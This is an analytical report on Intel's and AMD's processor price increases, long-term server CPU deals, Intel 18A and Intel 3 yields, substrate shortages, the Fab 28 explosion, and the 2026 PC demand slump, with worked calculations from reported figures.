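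Most of the new agreements cover about a year, and some customers discussed two years or longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers*. The agreements typically fix how many processors the customer will buy but not the price. Memory makers have signed similar agreements with large cloud companies, but those buyers usually get some idea of future prices in return for their commitment.

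Such a deal leaves the customer with all the risk of rising prices. A company that agrees to buy 1,000 processors a month, starting at $6,000 each, would pay $72 million over a year if the price stayed the same. If the price rose 5% a month, the company would pay about $95 million, a third more. The customer would benefit if prices fell, but few buyers expected that in July.

The customer gets a place in the queue, which matters a lot to a data center whose other equipment would stand idle without CPUs. US export controls keep the most advanced AI accelerators out of China but do not cover Xeon and EPYC processors. Intel and AMD get firmer evidence of future demand than ordinary orders provide, since Intel's customers can usually cancel those without penalty, and both companies remain free to raise prices. Neither responded to Reuters, so their side of the deals is unknown.

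### The increase reported for October

On 8 September 2026, DIGITIMES reported that supply-chain sources expected Intel to raise PC processor prices by another 10% (Chen, *Intel CPU prices reportedly rising 10% again*, 2026). Notebookcheck reported that the increase would take effect on 5 October and that Intel had not confirmed it (*Intel plans another 10 % PC CPU price hike in October*, 2026).

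The March 2027 date in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Intel reportedly set to hike CPU prices by 10%* is when DIGITIMES's sources expected Intel to launch its next major products, not the date of this price increase. The headline's June or July date for AMD also refers to product launches.

The sources did not identify the processors. TechSpot (2026) cautioned that nothing suggested every shop price would rise by exactly 10% on the same day. A PC chip that rose 10% in the first quarter and another 10% in October would cost 21% more than at the end of 2025. If the October increase applied to boxed desktop chips, the 270K Plus would go from $349 to about $384, which is 28% above its March launch price.

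### What a laptop buyer pays for the processor

TrendForce's analysts estimated in March how much these increases could add to the price of a laptop that cost $900 in early 2025. Memory and storage normally made up about 15% of the cost of its parts, and the processor, memory and storage together about 45%. The processor's share was therefore about 30%. If the brand and the shop keep their percentage margins, the laptop's price rises by

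processor's share of parts cost × increase in processor price

A 15% increase in the processor price adds 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%, or about $40. An increase of 5–10%, the ODMs' figure, adds $14 to $27.

Memory and storage add far more to the laptop's price than the processor does. TrendForce estimated that they would raise it by more than 30%, or over $270. With the processor included, the total increase approached 40%, or $360. That leaves less than $90 for the processor, at most about a quarter of the increase. The processor's share was probably smaller still, because its price would have to rise by about a third to add $90, which is more than the increases known in March.

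TrendForce also expected the processor, memory and storage together to grow from 45% to 58% of the cost of parts. The table shows what this forecast implies if the processor's price rises by 15% and the prices of all other parts stay the same.

| | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and storage | 15 | 41.5 |
| Processor | 30 | 34.5 |
| All other parts | 55 | 55 |
| Total | 100 | 131 |

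In this calculation the processor accounts for 4.5 of the 31 percentage points of added cost, or about a seventh. Its share of the total cost falls from 30% to 26% because memory prices rise much more. TrendForce estimates a total increase of nearly 40%, not 31%, so its estimate must include something that its published shares do not show, perhaps increases in the other parts.

In early February, TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory chips to rise by 90–95% in one quarter, several times more than the CPU increases reported for the whole spring. Ye Maosheng, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, had also said that processors would affect PC makers' costs less than memory.

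Li and Liu found that by July, laptops and desktops from Lenovo, HP, Asus and Acer had become more expensive in Chinese shops, some by over 1,000 yuan ($140). They attributed the increases to both memory and CPU prices. Apple's prices suggest how much memory alone could raise the price of a computer. The cheapest MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro chip rose 11%, from 17,999 to 19,999 yuan, although Apple designs its own processors and doesn't buy them from Intel or AMD.

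### Scarcity, costs or profit

Intel attributed its July increases to rising supply-chain costs and strong demand. Feng had given much the same reasons in March. ET News and DIGITIMES reported that Intel also wanted higher margins. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, had told investors in April that increasing the gross margin was his "top priority", according to Intel.

Tom's Hardware argued that demand contributed more to the price rises than costs did. TSMC makes the silicon for the whole desktop Arrow Lake family, so higher costs should have affected every model, but Intel raised prices on only the three that sold well. This is a good argument, but those three chips had gone on sale in March at a sizable discount, as TechInsights' *Intel and AMD Refresh Desktop SoCs* (2026) describes, so Intel had less room to absorb higher costs on them than on a $599 flagship.

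For the Xeons, the same article reasoned that Intel makes them itself and that more expensive chemicals could hardly matter for a processor costing thousands of dollars. That overlooks the substrates, which Intel buys and which Zinsner had said in April were getting more expensive. All seven Xeons for which Tom's Hardware lists both a 2025 price and a new one went up by 12.0%, from the 64-core model of 2023 to the newest 128-core one. If Intel had priced each model by its popularity, the percentages should differ. The uniform increase looks more like one decision about this whole group of server chips, made when most of Intel's Xeons were scarce.

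Scarcity best explains why customers accepted the increases. In April, Zinsner said the value of the Xeon orders Intel could not fill "starts with a B", meaning at least a billion dollars. Intel's data-center division had revenue of $5.1 billion that quarter. Demand exceeded supply by so much at the current price that Intel could charge more without selling fewer chips.

Intel's accounts show how much the increases could have contributed to its profits. In the first quarter, its adjusted gross margin was 41%, about 6.5 percentage points above its forecast. Revenue was $13.6 billion, or $1.4 billion more than expected. From these figures one can calculate the production costs:

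Forecast: $12.2 billion × (1 − 0.345) ≈ $8.0 billion

Actual: $13.6 billion × (1 − 0.41) ≈ $8.0 billion

Intel therefore earned an extra $1.4 billion at almost no extra production cost. Price increases can have this effect, but so can sales of old stock that a company has already written off, because its cost is not counted again when it is sold. Intel cited both, along with larger volumes, a better product mix and higher yields.

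Prices alone cannot explain the result. They would have had to average about 11% more than planned across everything Intel sold, from the first day of the quarter, and most of the increases came too late for that. For example, the notice that the British distributor Distec passed on raised prices on many Intel product lines from 29 March, according to Tech4Gamers. That was the first day of Intel's second quarter, since its third quarter ended on 26 September and its quarters normally last 13 weeks.

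In April, Zinsner told investors to expect a "full quarter of pricing actions" in the second quarter. He forecast that gross margin would still fall, to 39%, because Intel would sell more chips from its new and still expensive 18A process and less stock that it had already written off. Higher prices were partly covering higher costs, as he had said.

The actual margin was 41.8%, 2.8 points above the forecast. Intel attributed the margin to higher revenue, better yields, and higher average selling prices, which resulted from both product mix and price increases. Intel had already included the spring price increases in its forecast, so the 2.8-point difference does not measure their effect.

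From the first quarter to the second, revenue at Intel's data-center division grew by $1.2 billion and operating profit by about $1 billion, which raised its operating margin from 31% to 40%. If the 10–20% price increases reported by ODMs had applied to all of the division's first-quarter sales, they would have added $0.5–1.0 billion to revenue with no extra production cost. This is an upper limit, because the division also sells custom chips and some customers had older contracts. Intel also credited better product margins and lower operating expenses, but price increases of the reported size were large enough to explain much of the improvement.

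The PC division's operating margin fell from 33% to 26% that quarter despite the price increases, mostly because Intel took charges on its inventory. Tom's Hardware reported in September that Zinsner attributed the division's 13% revenue growth over the year to higher average selling prices, not to selling more chips. Part of the rise in average selling prices may have come from Intel steering PC makers towards more expensive models.

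Intel's gross margin was 43% in the third quarter, up from 38.2% a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). These figures follow standard accounting rules, so they are not directly comparable with the adjusted margins for the first two quarters. On 29 October, more than three weeks after the next PC price increase was reportedly due, Intel forecast a fourth-quarter margin of only 37.1% under the same rules. If that increase did take effect, Intel expected it to be too small to keep its margin from falling.

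## April to August 2026: Intel 18A output grows and laptop chips return

PC makers were still short of processors despite higher prices. They hoped to get more from 18A, Intel's newest manufacturing process, which Intel uses for its Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake laptop chips. In April, suppliers told DIGITIMES that the shortage could last until 18A yields improved.

### How 18A differs from older nodes

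A transistor is a tiny switch. Its gate turns the current through a channel on or off. In Intel 7 and Intel 3, the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides, so some current leaks through at the bottom when the switch is off. On 18A, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal ribbons, and the gate surrounds each one. Less current leaks, so the chip wastes less power. Intel calls its version of this gate-all-around design RibbonFET.

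18A also delivers power from the back of the wafer, a technique that Intel calls PowerVia. In older processors, power and signal wires share the limited space above the transistors, and voltage drops as current passes through many thin wires. Moving the power wires to the back leaves more room for signal wires and gives power a shorter path. In January 2026, Intel told investors that no other manufacturer was selling chips with both gate-all-around transistors and backside power. TSMC's 2 nm process has gate-all-around transistors but delivers power from the front.

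To reach the back of the transistors, Intel bonds the finished front of the wafer to a supporting wafer, turns the pair over, grinds away nearly all the original silicon, and then adds the power wires. HWCooling's *Intel reportedly solves the yield issues of its 1.8nm process* describes this handling and bonding as highly demanding. Each additional step can also add defects. In June 2026, Zinsner admitted that Intel had taken too big a step with 18A, which partly caused its delays, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026). Intel had since focused first on stabilizing the chips' performance and then on raising the yield month by month.

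### How 18A laptops free Intel 7 wafers

A laptop buyer who accepts an 18A chip no longer needs one made on Intel 7. One two-die Emerald Rapids Xeon uses as much wafer area as about 6.9 of the largest Raptor Lake chips. If buyers of a million of those chips switched to 18A, that would free enough wafers for about 145,000 of these Xeons. Laptop versions of Raptor Lake are smaller, so a million of them would free somewhat less.

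Intel was reportedly giving server and industrial customers priority for Intel 7 chips, so a consumer laptop maker that wanted Raptor Lake could get few extra chips even if thousands of other buyers switched to 18A. For most PC makers, relief would come mainly from the 18A chips themselves.

### How a better yield adds chips

In the simple defect model, yield = e^(−area × defect density). Cutting the defect density from 0.5 to 0.3 per cm² raises the yield of a 1 cm² chip from 61% to 74%, so the same wafers produce 22% more working chips. These numbers are illustrative, not Intel's, but the chip size is realistic, since Panther Lake's main computing die measures roughly 1.1 cm². The table applies the same improvement to a smaller and a larger chip.

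| Chip area | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² | Additional working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm² | 78% | 86% | 11% |
| 1 cm² | 61% | 74% | 22% |
| 4 cm² | 14% | 30% | 123% |

Raising yield can also increase output sooner than adding machines. If engineers fix a fault in one of the last manufacturing steps, even wafers already most of the way through the fab produce more working chips.

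Intel has described the pace of improvement but has not published the yield itself. In late 2025, Intel's John Pitzer said that 18A yields had been improving by an average of about 7% a month, according to Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*. Tan still gave a rate of 7–8% in May 2026, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). These are probably relative increases, because seven percentage points a month would add 84 points in a year. At a relative 7% a month, the yield grows in a year by a factor of

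1.07^12 ≈ 2.25

No yield can exceed 100%, so if Intel kept up this pace for a year, its yield must have started below about 44%. The pace also can't last, because a process with a 60% yield would reach 100% in less than eight months.

### Three descriptions of the same yield

In January, Tan told investors that 18A yields matched Intel's internal plans but were "still below where I want them to be". In April, he described them as below expectations in DIGITIMES, and six days later as ahead of internal projections.

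All three descriptions can be true. Intel might, for example, have planned a yield of 55% for January and 60% for April, while Tan wanted 75%. If the actual yield was 55% in January and 65% in April, it matched the plan in January, beat it in April, and was below what Tan wanted both times. DIGITIMES did not date the remark it reported, which closely resembles what Tan said in January and may be the same remark, slightly changed in translation.

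In July, Intel said that 18A yields were ahead of targets it had set in March, and Tan said he kept raising the internal targets. Without knowing those targets, people outside Intel can infer little about the actual yield. In October 2025, Zinsner had used a more demanding standard, yields typical of the industry, which he did not expect until 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

In early July 2026, BlueFin Research Partners, a firm that writes research for investors, reported that Intel had solved a "wafer-to-wafer" yield problem on 18A. Journalists disagreed about what the term meant. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, took it to mean that yields had varied too much from one wafer to the next, while HWCooling thought it referred to defects from bonding two wafers together.

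TechSpot wrote that mature nodes typically have 0.1 to 0.2 defects per cm² and that 18A had probably reached the lower end of that range. At those densities, the simple model gives a yield of 80–90% for the main Panther Lake die, which would be very good for a process less than a year into volume production. On 23 July, however, Intel forecast that the cost of its main Panther Lake chip would fall by another 20% in 2026, with more reductions in 2027. If the yield was already 90%, even a perfect one would cut the cost of the silicon by only about 10%, so the rest would have to come from cheaper wafers or packaging. BlueFin may be right, but Intel's statements do not confirm a yield that high.

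TechSpot also reported that Intel's two 18A sites, in Arizona and Oregon, together produced about 30,000 wafers a month. HWCooling and Shilov instead wrote that Intel was still working towards 12,000–15,000 wafers a month at each site. A rough calculation supports their account. A wafer has room for about 557 Panther Lake dies, so at a yield of 80%, 30,000 wafers a month would produce about 40 million good dies a quarter. Intel sold close to that many PC processors a quarter in total, and many of those were made on Intel 7 or by TSMC. Intel also used some 18A wafers for server chips, but it was unlikely to be finishing 30,000 wafers a month already.

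### Output rises by half in one quarter

Intel reported that 18A output in the second quarter was about 25% above its target and more than 50% higher than in the first. If output was 1.5 times the first-quarter level and 1.25 times the target, then the target was

1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2

times the first-quarter level. Intel had therefore planned an increase of about 20% and achieved one more than twice as large.

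Intel did not specify whether "output" meant finished wafers or working chips. If it meant working chips, yields rising by 7% a month would explain an increase of about 23% over three months, and the rest would have to come from additional wafers and faster production. If it meant wafers, the number of working chips rose even more, by about 84% if yields improved at the same pace. Either way, the growth was from a small base, because Intel had shipped its first 18A products only around the end of 2025.

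The cost of the main Panther Lake chip had fallen by about 50% since the start of the year. Better yields probably explain a large part of this, but not all. If yields rose 7% a month for six months, each wafer would produce 1.5 times as many good chips, which would reduce the silicon cost of each chip by a third. To halve it, Intel would also have to make each wafer about 25% cheaper. Intel attributed its lower wafer costs to higher yields, shorter cycle times and larger production volumes, which spread the fixed cost of a fab over more wafers.

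Intel's sales point to the newer chips as the source of growth. Client revenue rose 15% from the first quarter, to $8.9 billion. Revenue from chips for AI PCs rose 26% and made up two thirds of the total. From these figures one can estimate how the rest of the PC business did:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for AI PCs | $4.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| All other client products | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

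Almost all the growth therefore came from chips for AI PCs, while revenue from everything else, including Raptor Lake, was flat despite the spring price rises. Intel's AI PC category also includes Core Ultra chips with silicon from TSMC, so these figures do not show how much of the growth came from 18A. Intel said its Intel 7 factories had also produced more than planned, but little of any extra output seems to have gone into PC chips.

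### Why PC makers hesitated to switch

Intel's push in May to move PC makers to 18A by withholding additional Intel 7 chips ran into several obstacles, the most obvious being price. Raptor Lake laptops were popular because they offered good performance for the money. In May, they were 11 of the top 30 laptops on the German price comparison site Geizhals, according to heise online. A PC maker that replaced them with Panther Lake models risked losing the customers who had chosen Raptor Lake because it was cheap.

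Intel designed Wildcat Lake, sold as Core Series 3, for such buyers. The chip brought 18A to cheaper laptops, and Intel said it could sell the first version of the silicon without the corrections that often delay a new chip. But Wildcat Lake had been on the market for barely a month when Nikkei reported Intel's push, so PC makers had little evidence of how well it would sell.

A company that started a three-month redesign in May could not finish before August, so laptops redesigned under pressure from Intel cannot explain much of the second-quarter increase in processor shipments. Most of those chips probably went into models that PC makers had already planned, or into stock for later ones. Intel counted more than 200 laptop designs with its Series 3 chips in January and more than 400 designs for consumers and businesses by July, though the later figure may include a wider range of products.

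Memory type was another obstacle, because Raptor Lake works with both DDR4 and DDR5, while Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake need DDR5 or its low-power relative LPDDR5X. PC makers could not use their DDR4 stock in 18A laptops, which mattered more than usual in 2026 because replacement memory was so expensive. In October, a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms Nova Lake will use advanced 18A-P node* described Intel's Robert Hallock as hinting at a return to Raptor Lake for DDR4 computers, which suggests that demand for them remained.

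Pushing 18A benefited Intel even where it did little for a PC maker that wanted cheap chips. Every additional wafer gives Intel's engineers more data for finding defects, which, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, helps the company bring down the cost of the new process.

### Laptop chips recover and desktop chips do not

In August, Mercury Research published the best evidence of how far supply had recovered. Total CPU shipments, including Arm chips, grew by more than 10% from the first quarter to the second, although they normally fall slightly at that time of year. Mercury's Dean McCarron attributed the growth to "a large increase in Intel's CPU supplies", especially for laptops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop CPU shipments crater 20% amid high component costs*. Martin quotes him as saying that Intel had added "millions" of laptop processors to its quarterly supply.

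The table shows how total x86 shipments changed over the year and AMD's share of them. Intel had nearly all the rest.

| | Total shipments, year over year | AMD, Q2 2025 | AMD, Q1 2026 | AMD, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop CPUs | Slightly higher | 20.6% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| Desktop CPUs | Down more than 20% | 32.2% | 33.2% | 34.9% |
| Server CPUs | Up nearly 20% | 27.3% | 33.2% | 34.5% |

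Intel's laptop chip sales recovered, but probably not to their level of a year earlier. Its share fell from 79.4% to 71.1% over that year, so if total laptop shipments grew by 3%, Intel shipped about 8% fewer laptop chips. The total would have had to grow by almost 12% for Intel to ship as many as before, which is more than the modest growth McCarron described.

AMD's laptop share still rose slightly from the first quarter, so its shipments must have grown about 3% faster than Intel's. PC makers evidently did not drop AMD as soon as Intel could deliver again. Some also turned to Arm. TechRadar's *AMD quietly grabs record share in servers and laptops* reports strong growth at Apple and solid growth in Arm-based Chromebooks, which fits earlier reports that Chromebook makers were switching to MediaTek.

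Desktop shipments, which McCarron called "ugly", fell for different reasons. He blamed higher PC prices and a limited supply of graphics cards, which discouraged people from buying gaming computers. If total desktop shipments fell by exactly 20%, the market shares imply that Intel's fell by about 23% and AMD's by about 13%. A shortage of Raptor Lake chips, which include desktop processors, could explain some of Intel's larger drop. But AMD's desktop shipments also fell, and shops had plenty of desktop chips in spring, so weak demand better explains most of Intel's drop.

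Jon Peddie Research found a similar result for laptops and desktops combined. Client CPU shipments rose 9.4% from the first quarter but were 1.1% lower than a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *AMD now ships more than 30% of x86 PC CPUs* (2026). Because shipments had fallen 15% in the first quarter, that rise still left them about 7% below their level at the end of 2025. The firm warned that PC makers were partly refilling stocks that had shrunk when Intel could not deliver enough processors. Shipment figures count these processors even if nobody has ordered the PCs they are for.

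### What the recovery means for the April warning

These figures support the April reports that laptop processors were scarce. Mercury described the two quarters before the recovery as heavily constrained by supply. Jon Peddie Research, which had explained the weak first quarter without mentioning a shortage, now called it "a rough supply quarter for Intel". If weak demand had been the only cause of the low shipments, a large increase in Intel's supply would not have raised them so much.

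The warning that the shortage might last for some time was too pessimistic for laptop chips as a whole, because supply grew strongly in the quarter when DIGITIMES published its report. The report could still be right about mid-April, since quarterly totals combine April's deliveries with those of May and June. Tan said in July that the output of Intel's factories was growing every month, so April was probably the tightest month of the quarter.

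Mercury's published totals also do not separate Raptor Lake from newer laptop chips. A PC maker could get more Panther Lake processors in June and still be unable to buy the Raptor Lake model its boards needed. Intel's flat revenue from older chips and Advantech's complaint in August that Intel CPUs were still scarce suggest that this happened. The suppliers who told DIGITIMES that relief depended on 18A were partly right, because more 18A chips helped companies that could use them but did much less for those that had to keep an older design.

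### Why Xeon 6 gained little from 18A

Intel makes Xeon 6's compute dies on Intel 3, so better yields on 18A do not increase their supply. Laptop buyers who switched from Raptor Lake freed Intel 7 wafers, which Intel could use for Xeon 6's I/O dies. But each processor needs both kinds of die, so extra I/O dies do not increase Xeon 6 output when compute dies are scarcer.

Panther Lake can even add to the pressure on Intel 3, the node Intel uses for Xeon 6. The laptop chip consists of several dies, and versions with the smaller of its two graphics dies take up some Intel 3 capacity because Intel makes that die on the node.

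Intel launched its first 18A server processor, Xeon 6+ (code-named Clearwater Forest), in the second quarter. It uses many small, efficient cores, which suit cloud and network software that can divide its work among them. It is a poor substitute for a Xeon 6 with fewer, faster cores when a job depends on the speed of each core. Intel also has to divide its 18A wafers between Xeon 6+ and Panther Lake. The computing dies in Xeon 6+ sit on larger base dies that Intel says use a version of Intel 3, so making more of these chips also takes capacity on the node that was already limiting the supply of Xeon 6.

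On 23 July, Intel said supply was still very tight and that it expected most of the next increase in server chips late in the third quarter and in the fourth.

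## July to December 2026: server chips stay short while PC demand falls

Intel delivered more server chips in the third quarter of 2026, which ended on 26 September, but demand grew faster. On 29 October, Tan told analysts he was "disappointed" that Intel had not met this demand (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). He also said on the call that PC makers had begun to warn of a slowdown. Intel had too few chips for both markets in spring, and by autumn it still had too few Xeons, though PC makers were cutting their orders.

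### Record data-center sales and a weaker PC business

Intel's data-center revenue grew 78% from a year earlier, its fastest growth in 15 years, while its PC revenue fell 5% (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*). AMD's data-center revenue almost doubled, while its combined PC (client) and gaming revenue fell 8%. AMD's PC revenue grew, so the decline came entirely from gaming, which consists mostly of console chips and graphics cards (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). The 2025 figures in the table are calculated from the 2026 figures and the growth rates.

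| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, data centers and AI | $4.1 billion | $7.3 billion | +78% |
| Intel, PCs and related products | $8.5 billion | $8.1 billion | −5% |
| AMD, data centers | $4.3 billion | $8.5 billion | +97% |
| AMD, PCs | $2.8 billion | $2.9 billion | +7% |
| AMD, gaming | $1.3 billion | $0.8 billion | about −40% |

AMD's data-center revenue includes AI accelerators, so it is a poor measure of CPU sales. But Su said server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). AMD had forecast growth of more than 80%.

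The number of server chips grew much more slowly than revenue. Jon Peddie Research counted 8.13 million server CPUs in the third quarter, 23% more than the 6.59 million of a year earlier and 4% more than in the second quarter. Mercury's figures put AMD's share at 27.8% in the third quarter of 2025 and 35.5% a year later. Applying those shares to the totals gives a rough estimate for each company:

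Intel: 4.76 million → 5.24 million, or about 10% more

AMD: 1.83 million → 2.89 million, or about 58% more

The estimate combines two firms' data, and Jon Peddie Research itself put AMD's latest share slightly lower, at 34.1%. Even so, Intel's 78% revenue growth clearly did not come mainly from selling more processors. If CPUs had brought in all the division's revenue, revenue per chip would have risen about 60%. Some of the growth came from custom chips, whose revenue more than doubled, and the rest came from more expensive models and higher prices. Intel's record quarter is therefore consistent with a continuing shortage of Xeons.

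Intel forecast total fourth-quarter revenue of $15–16 billion, down from $16.5 billion in the third quarter. It expected PC sales to fall 20%, or about $1.6 billion. The midpoint of the forecast was only $1 billion below third-quarter revenue, so Intel must have expected its other businesses, mainly data centers, to add about $600 million.

Analysts had expected much more, $17.1 billion on average, according to LSEG data cited in EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026). Martin gives the average as $15.61 billion, but a forecast that close to expectations is unlikely to have sent Intel's shares down 16–20% that evening.

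### From too few chips to too few buyers

Worldwide PC shipments fell by more than a fifth in the third quarter. Gartner estimated 55.4 million, 22.4% fewer than a year earlier, and the research firm Counterpoint estimated 57 million, a fall of 21%, according to EconoTimes. Gartner blamed expensive memory and storage, scarce components and a lack of affordable models. Counterpoint said higher prices made it harder for consumers to justify replacing a computer, and expected a 27% fall in the fourth quarter.

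In April, a PC maker's output depended on its processors (C) and its memory (M, at m per computer). Demand can set the limit too. If customers will buy only B computers at the current price, the company can sell

N = min(C, M/m, B)

Suppose a laptop maker has enough memory and 1,000 willing buyers in April, but only 500 processors, so it sells 500 laptops. By October it can get 900 processors because Intel has increased its supply of laptop chips. But expensive memory has raised laptop prices so much that only 700 people still want one. That would leave the company with 200 unused processors, so it orders fewer.

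Tan blamed both the price and the availability of memory. He said the slowdown had accelerated over the previous two months and that PC makers were reducing their stocks to match weaker sales to customers.

When PC sales fall, processor orders fall further because PC makers also reduce their stocks. Suppose a PC maker sells 100 laptops a week and keeps enough processors for eight weeks, or 800. If sales fall 20%, to 80 a week, it needs only 640 processors in stock. To use up the extra 160 over eight weeks, it has to order 20 fewer a week than it uses, so its orders fall 40%, from 100 a week to 60, until the surplus is gone.

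This adjustment had probably only begun by September. Client CPU shipments in the third quarter were 60.8 million, 6.5% lower than a year earlier, according to Jon Peddie Research, while PC shipments had fallen by more than 20%. In the third quarter of 2025, PC shipments had exceeded Intel and AMD's client CPU shipments by about six million, partly because Macs and other Arm computers don't use x86 processors. In the third quarter of 2026, client CPU shipments exceeded Gartner's count of PC shipments by about five million.

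The two counts cover different products, and some processors go into home-built desktops that PC figures leave out. But such a large change suggests that many chips went into stock. Jon Peddie Research wrote that PC makers kept their inventories lean. That is hard to reconcile with these numbers unless most of the surplus was with distributors or in unfinished machines.

Mercury Research found that demand had weakened quickly late in the quarter. Lilly reports that Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, wrote that Intel's and AMD's results pointed to a fall of more than 20% in client CPUs in the fourth quarter. Laptop chips had driven the second-quarter recovery but accounted for all of the third-quarter decline. Their shipments fell by more than 10% at both companies, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel 5,1 százalékpontot nyert az asztali processzorok piacán* (2026), a Hungarian report on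 Mercury's figures.

Intel gained 5.1 percentage points of desktop market share in one quarter, and AMD fell from about 35% to 29.9%. Mercury thought Intel had probably sent more products to the desktop market, which it had previously undersupplied, because laptop demand was falling. AMD depends more on gaming PCs, and a shortage of graphics cards was holding those back. AMD also acknowledged that demand for its products exceeded supply. It may have used some desktop chiplets in EPYC server processors instead, but Mercury said the exact cause was hard to determine.

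Intel said the PC slowdown would last at least through the first half of 2027, and Tan expected it to continue until memory supply and prices began to return to normal. Su said AMD was planning for PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027.

Expensive memory raised server prices too, but it discouraged server buyers much less than PC buyers. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that some server makers raised prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed contracts, and that financial companies still paid because they valued the computing power so highly. A data-center owner that delays buying a server loses the income it would have earned, whereas a household can easily keep its old laptop for another year.

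### Yield and cycle time on Intel 3

In October, Tan gave three reasons why Intel could not make enough server chips. The first was the yield and cycle time of Intel 3, the process Intel uses for Xeon 6 compute dies. He said both were improving, but that he was "demanding significant execution from the team".

Yield matters a great deal for these chips because their dies are large. For a 6 cm² die, roughly the size of the largest computing dies in Xeon 6, cutting the defect density from 0.2 to 0.15 per cm² raises the yield from 30% to 41% in the simple defect model. The same wafers then produce 35% more perfect dies. These defect densities are illustrative, and the gain in saleable processors would be smaller because Intel can sell many imperfect dies with some cores switched off.

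A long cycle time delays deliveries and slows efforts to improve yield. If a wafer takes 13 weeks to make, engineers who change an early manufacturing step wait almost that long to test the finished chips, so they can complete only about four such experiments in a row in a year. With a ten-week cycle, they could complete five.

Three months earlier, Tan and Zinsner (2026) had reported in *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* that the company's Intel 3 factories exceeded their volume targets in the second quarter. But Zinsner also said that Intel's outlook for server CPU demand had improved again since April.

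### A shortage of substrates

The second limit was an industry-wide shortage of advanced organic substrates for EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), Intel's technology for joining several dies in one package. The bridge is a small piece of silicon inside the substrate, under the edges of two neighbouring dies. Manufacturers can make much finer wires on silicon than in an ordinary substrate, so the dies can exchange data almost as quickly as if they were one chip.

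An organic substrate consists of copper wiring between layers of resin. For EMIB, the manufacturer also has to make a cavity for each bridge, place the bridge precisely and add more layers on top. Server substrates are large, so fewer fit on each production panel, and a single fault can ruin the whole piece. Accelerators need large substrates too, so Intel competes with accelerator makers for the same suppliers.

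Intel cannot solve this problem by making more wafers, and its plans to package chips for other companies could make it worse. In July, it reported a growing backlog of orders for EMIB-T, a newer version of its EMIB packaging technology, and aimed to help those customers raise production in 2027.

### The explosion in Israel

On 14 October, an explosion killed two workers and seriously injured a third at Fab 28, Intel's factory in Kiryat Gat, southern Israel. The neck of a gas cylinder exploded while workers were unloading it from a truck, according to Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026). Two days later, Intel still had not said whether the accident had affected production (Hsiao, *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast*, 2026).

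Intel revealed on its October earnings call that the factory had been closed for about two weeks. Tan said the closure would reduce fourth-quarter shipments of 10-nanometer server CPUs, the older Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids Xeons. Globes reports that the factory also produces Alder Lake and Raptor Lake laptop chips. PC makers had struggled to get those in spring, but by October they were ordering fewer chips.

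Zinsner expected the closure to cost about $300 million in revenue in the fourth quarter and a similar amount in the first quarter of 2027, $600 million in all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*. The severe six-month disruption mentioned in the article's headline refers to the two quarters in which Intel expected to lose sales.

A two-week closure can reduce sales in two quarters because wafers were at every stage of production when the factory stopped. Nearly finished wafers would have become processors on sale in November or December, while those just started would not have left the factory until January. Some wafers also spoil if they wait too long between steps, for example because a freshly cleaned surface reacts with the air. Zinsner said Intel was still checking which wafers it could use and called the estimate preliminary. He expected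 production to restart by about 1 November but did not guarantee it.

The $300 million is about 4% of Intel's data-center revenue in the third quarter. The accident would also lower Intel's gross margin in the fourth quarter by two percentage points, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Halálos robbanás az Intel izraeli gyárában* (2026). Lost sales alone do not explain that much. Intel forecast an adjusted margin of 38% on revenue of $15.5 billion, or a gross profit of about $5.9 billion. Adding back $300 million of sales at no extra cost gives

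(5.89 + 0.30) / 15.8 ≈ 39.2%

Intel would need about $130 million more profit to reach 40%. Spoiled wafers and the cost of running an idle factory could account for the difference.

### Why idle PC capacity makes few extra Xeons

When PC makers order fewer chips, Intel can use the spare capacity to make other products. But most of that capacity is on a process that Xeon 6 doesn't use. The table shows what each kind of spare capacity could produce.

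| PC chip with falling orders | Process | Possible server product | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake | Intel 18A | Xeon 6+ | Also needs Intel 3 base dies and EMIB substrates |
| Raptor Lake | Intel 7 | Older Xeons, or input/output dies for Xeon 6 | Input/output dies are useless without computing dies |
| Some Panther Lake graphics dies and low-power Arrow Lake chips | Intel 3 | Computing dies for Xeon 6 | Small volume, and Xeon 6 also needs substrates |
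| Most Arrow Lake chips | TSMC N3 | No current Xeon | Intel makes Xeons on its own processes |

Intel's most useful switch is probably from making Raptor Lake to making the older Xeons. In spring this would have taken chips away from PC makers that badly needed them, but by late 2026 some of those chips had fewer buyers. Intel could use its Intel 7 lines in Arizona to replace part of what it had lost in Israel. But wafers started in November would not become finished processors until about March. The largest of these older Xeons also use EMIB, so a shortage of substrates could delay them too.

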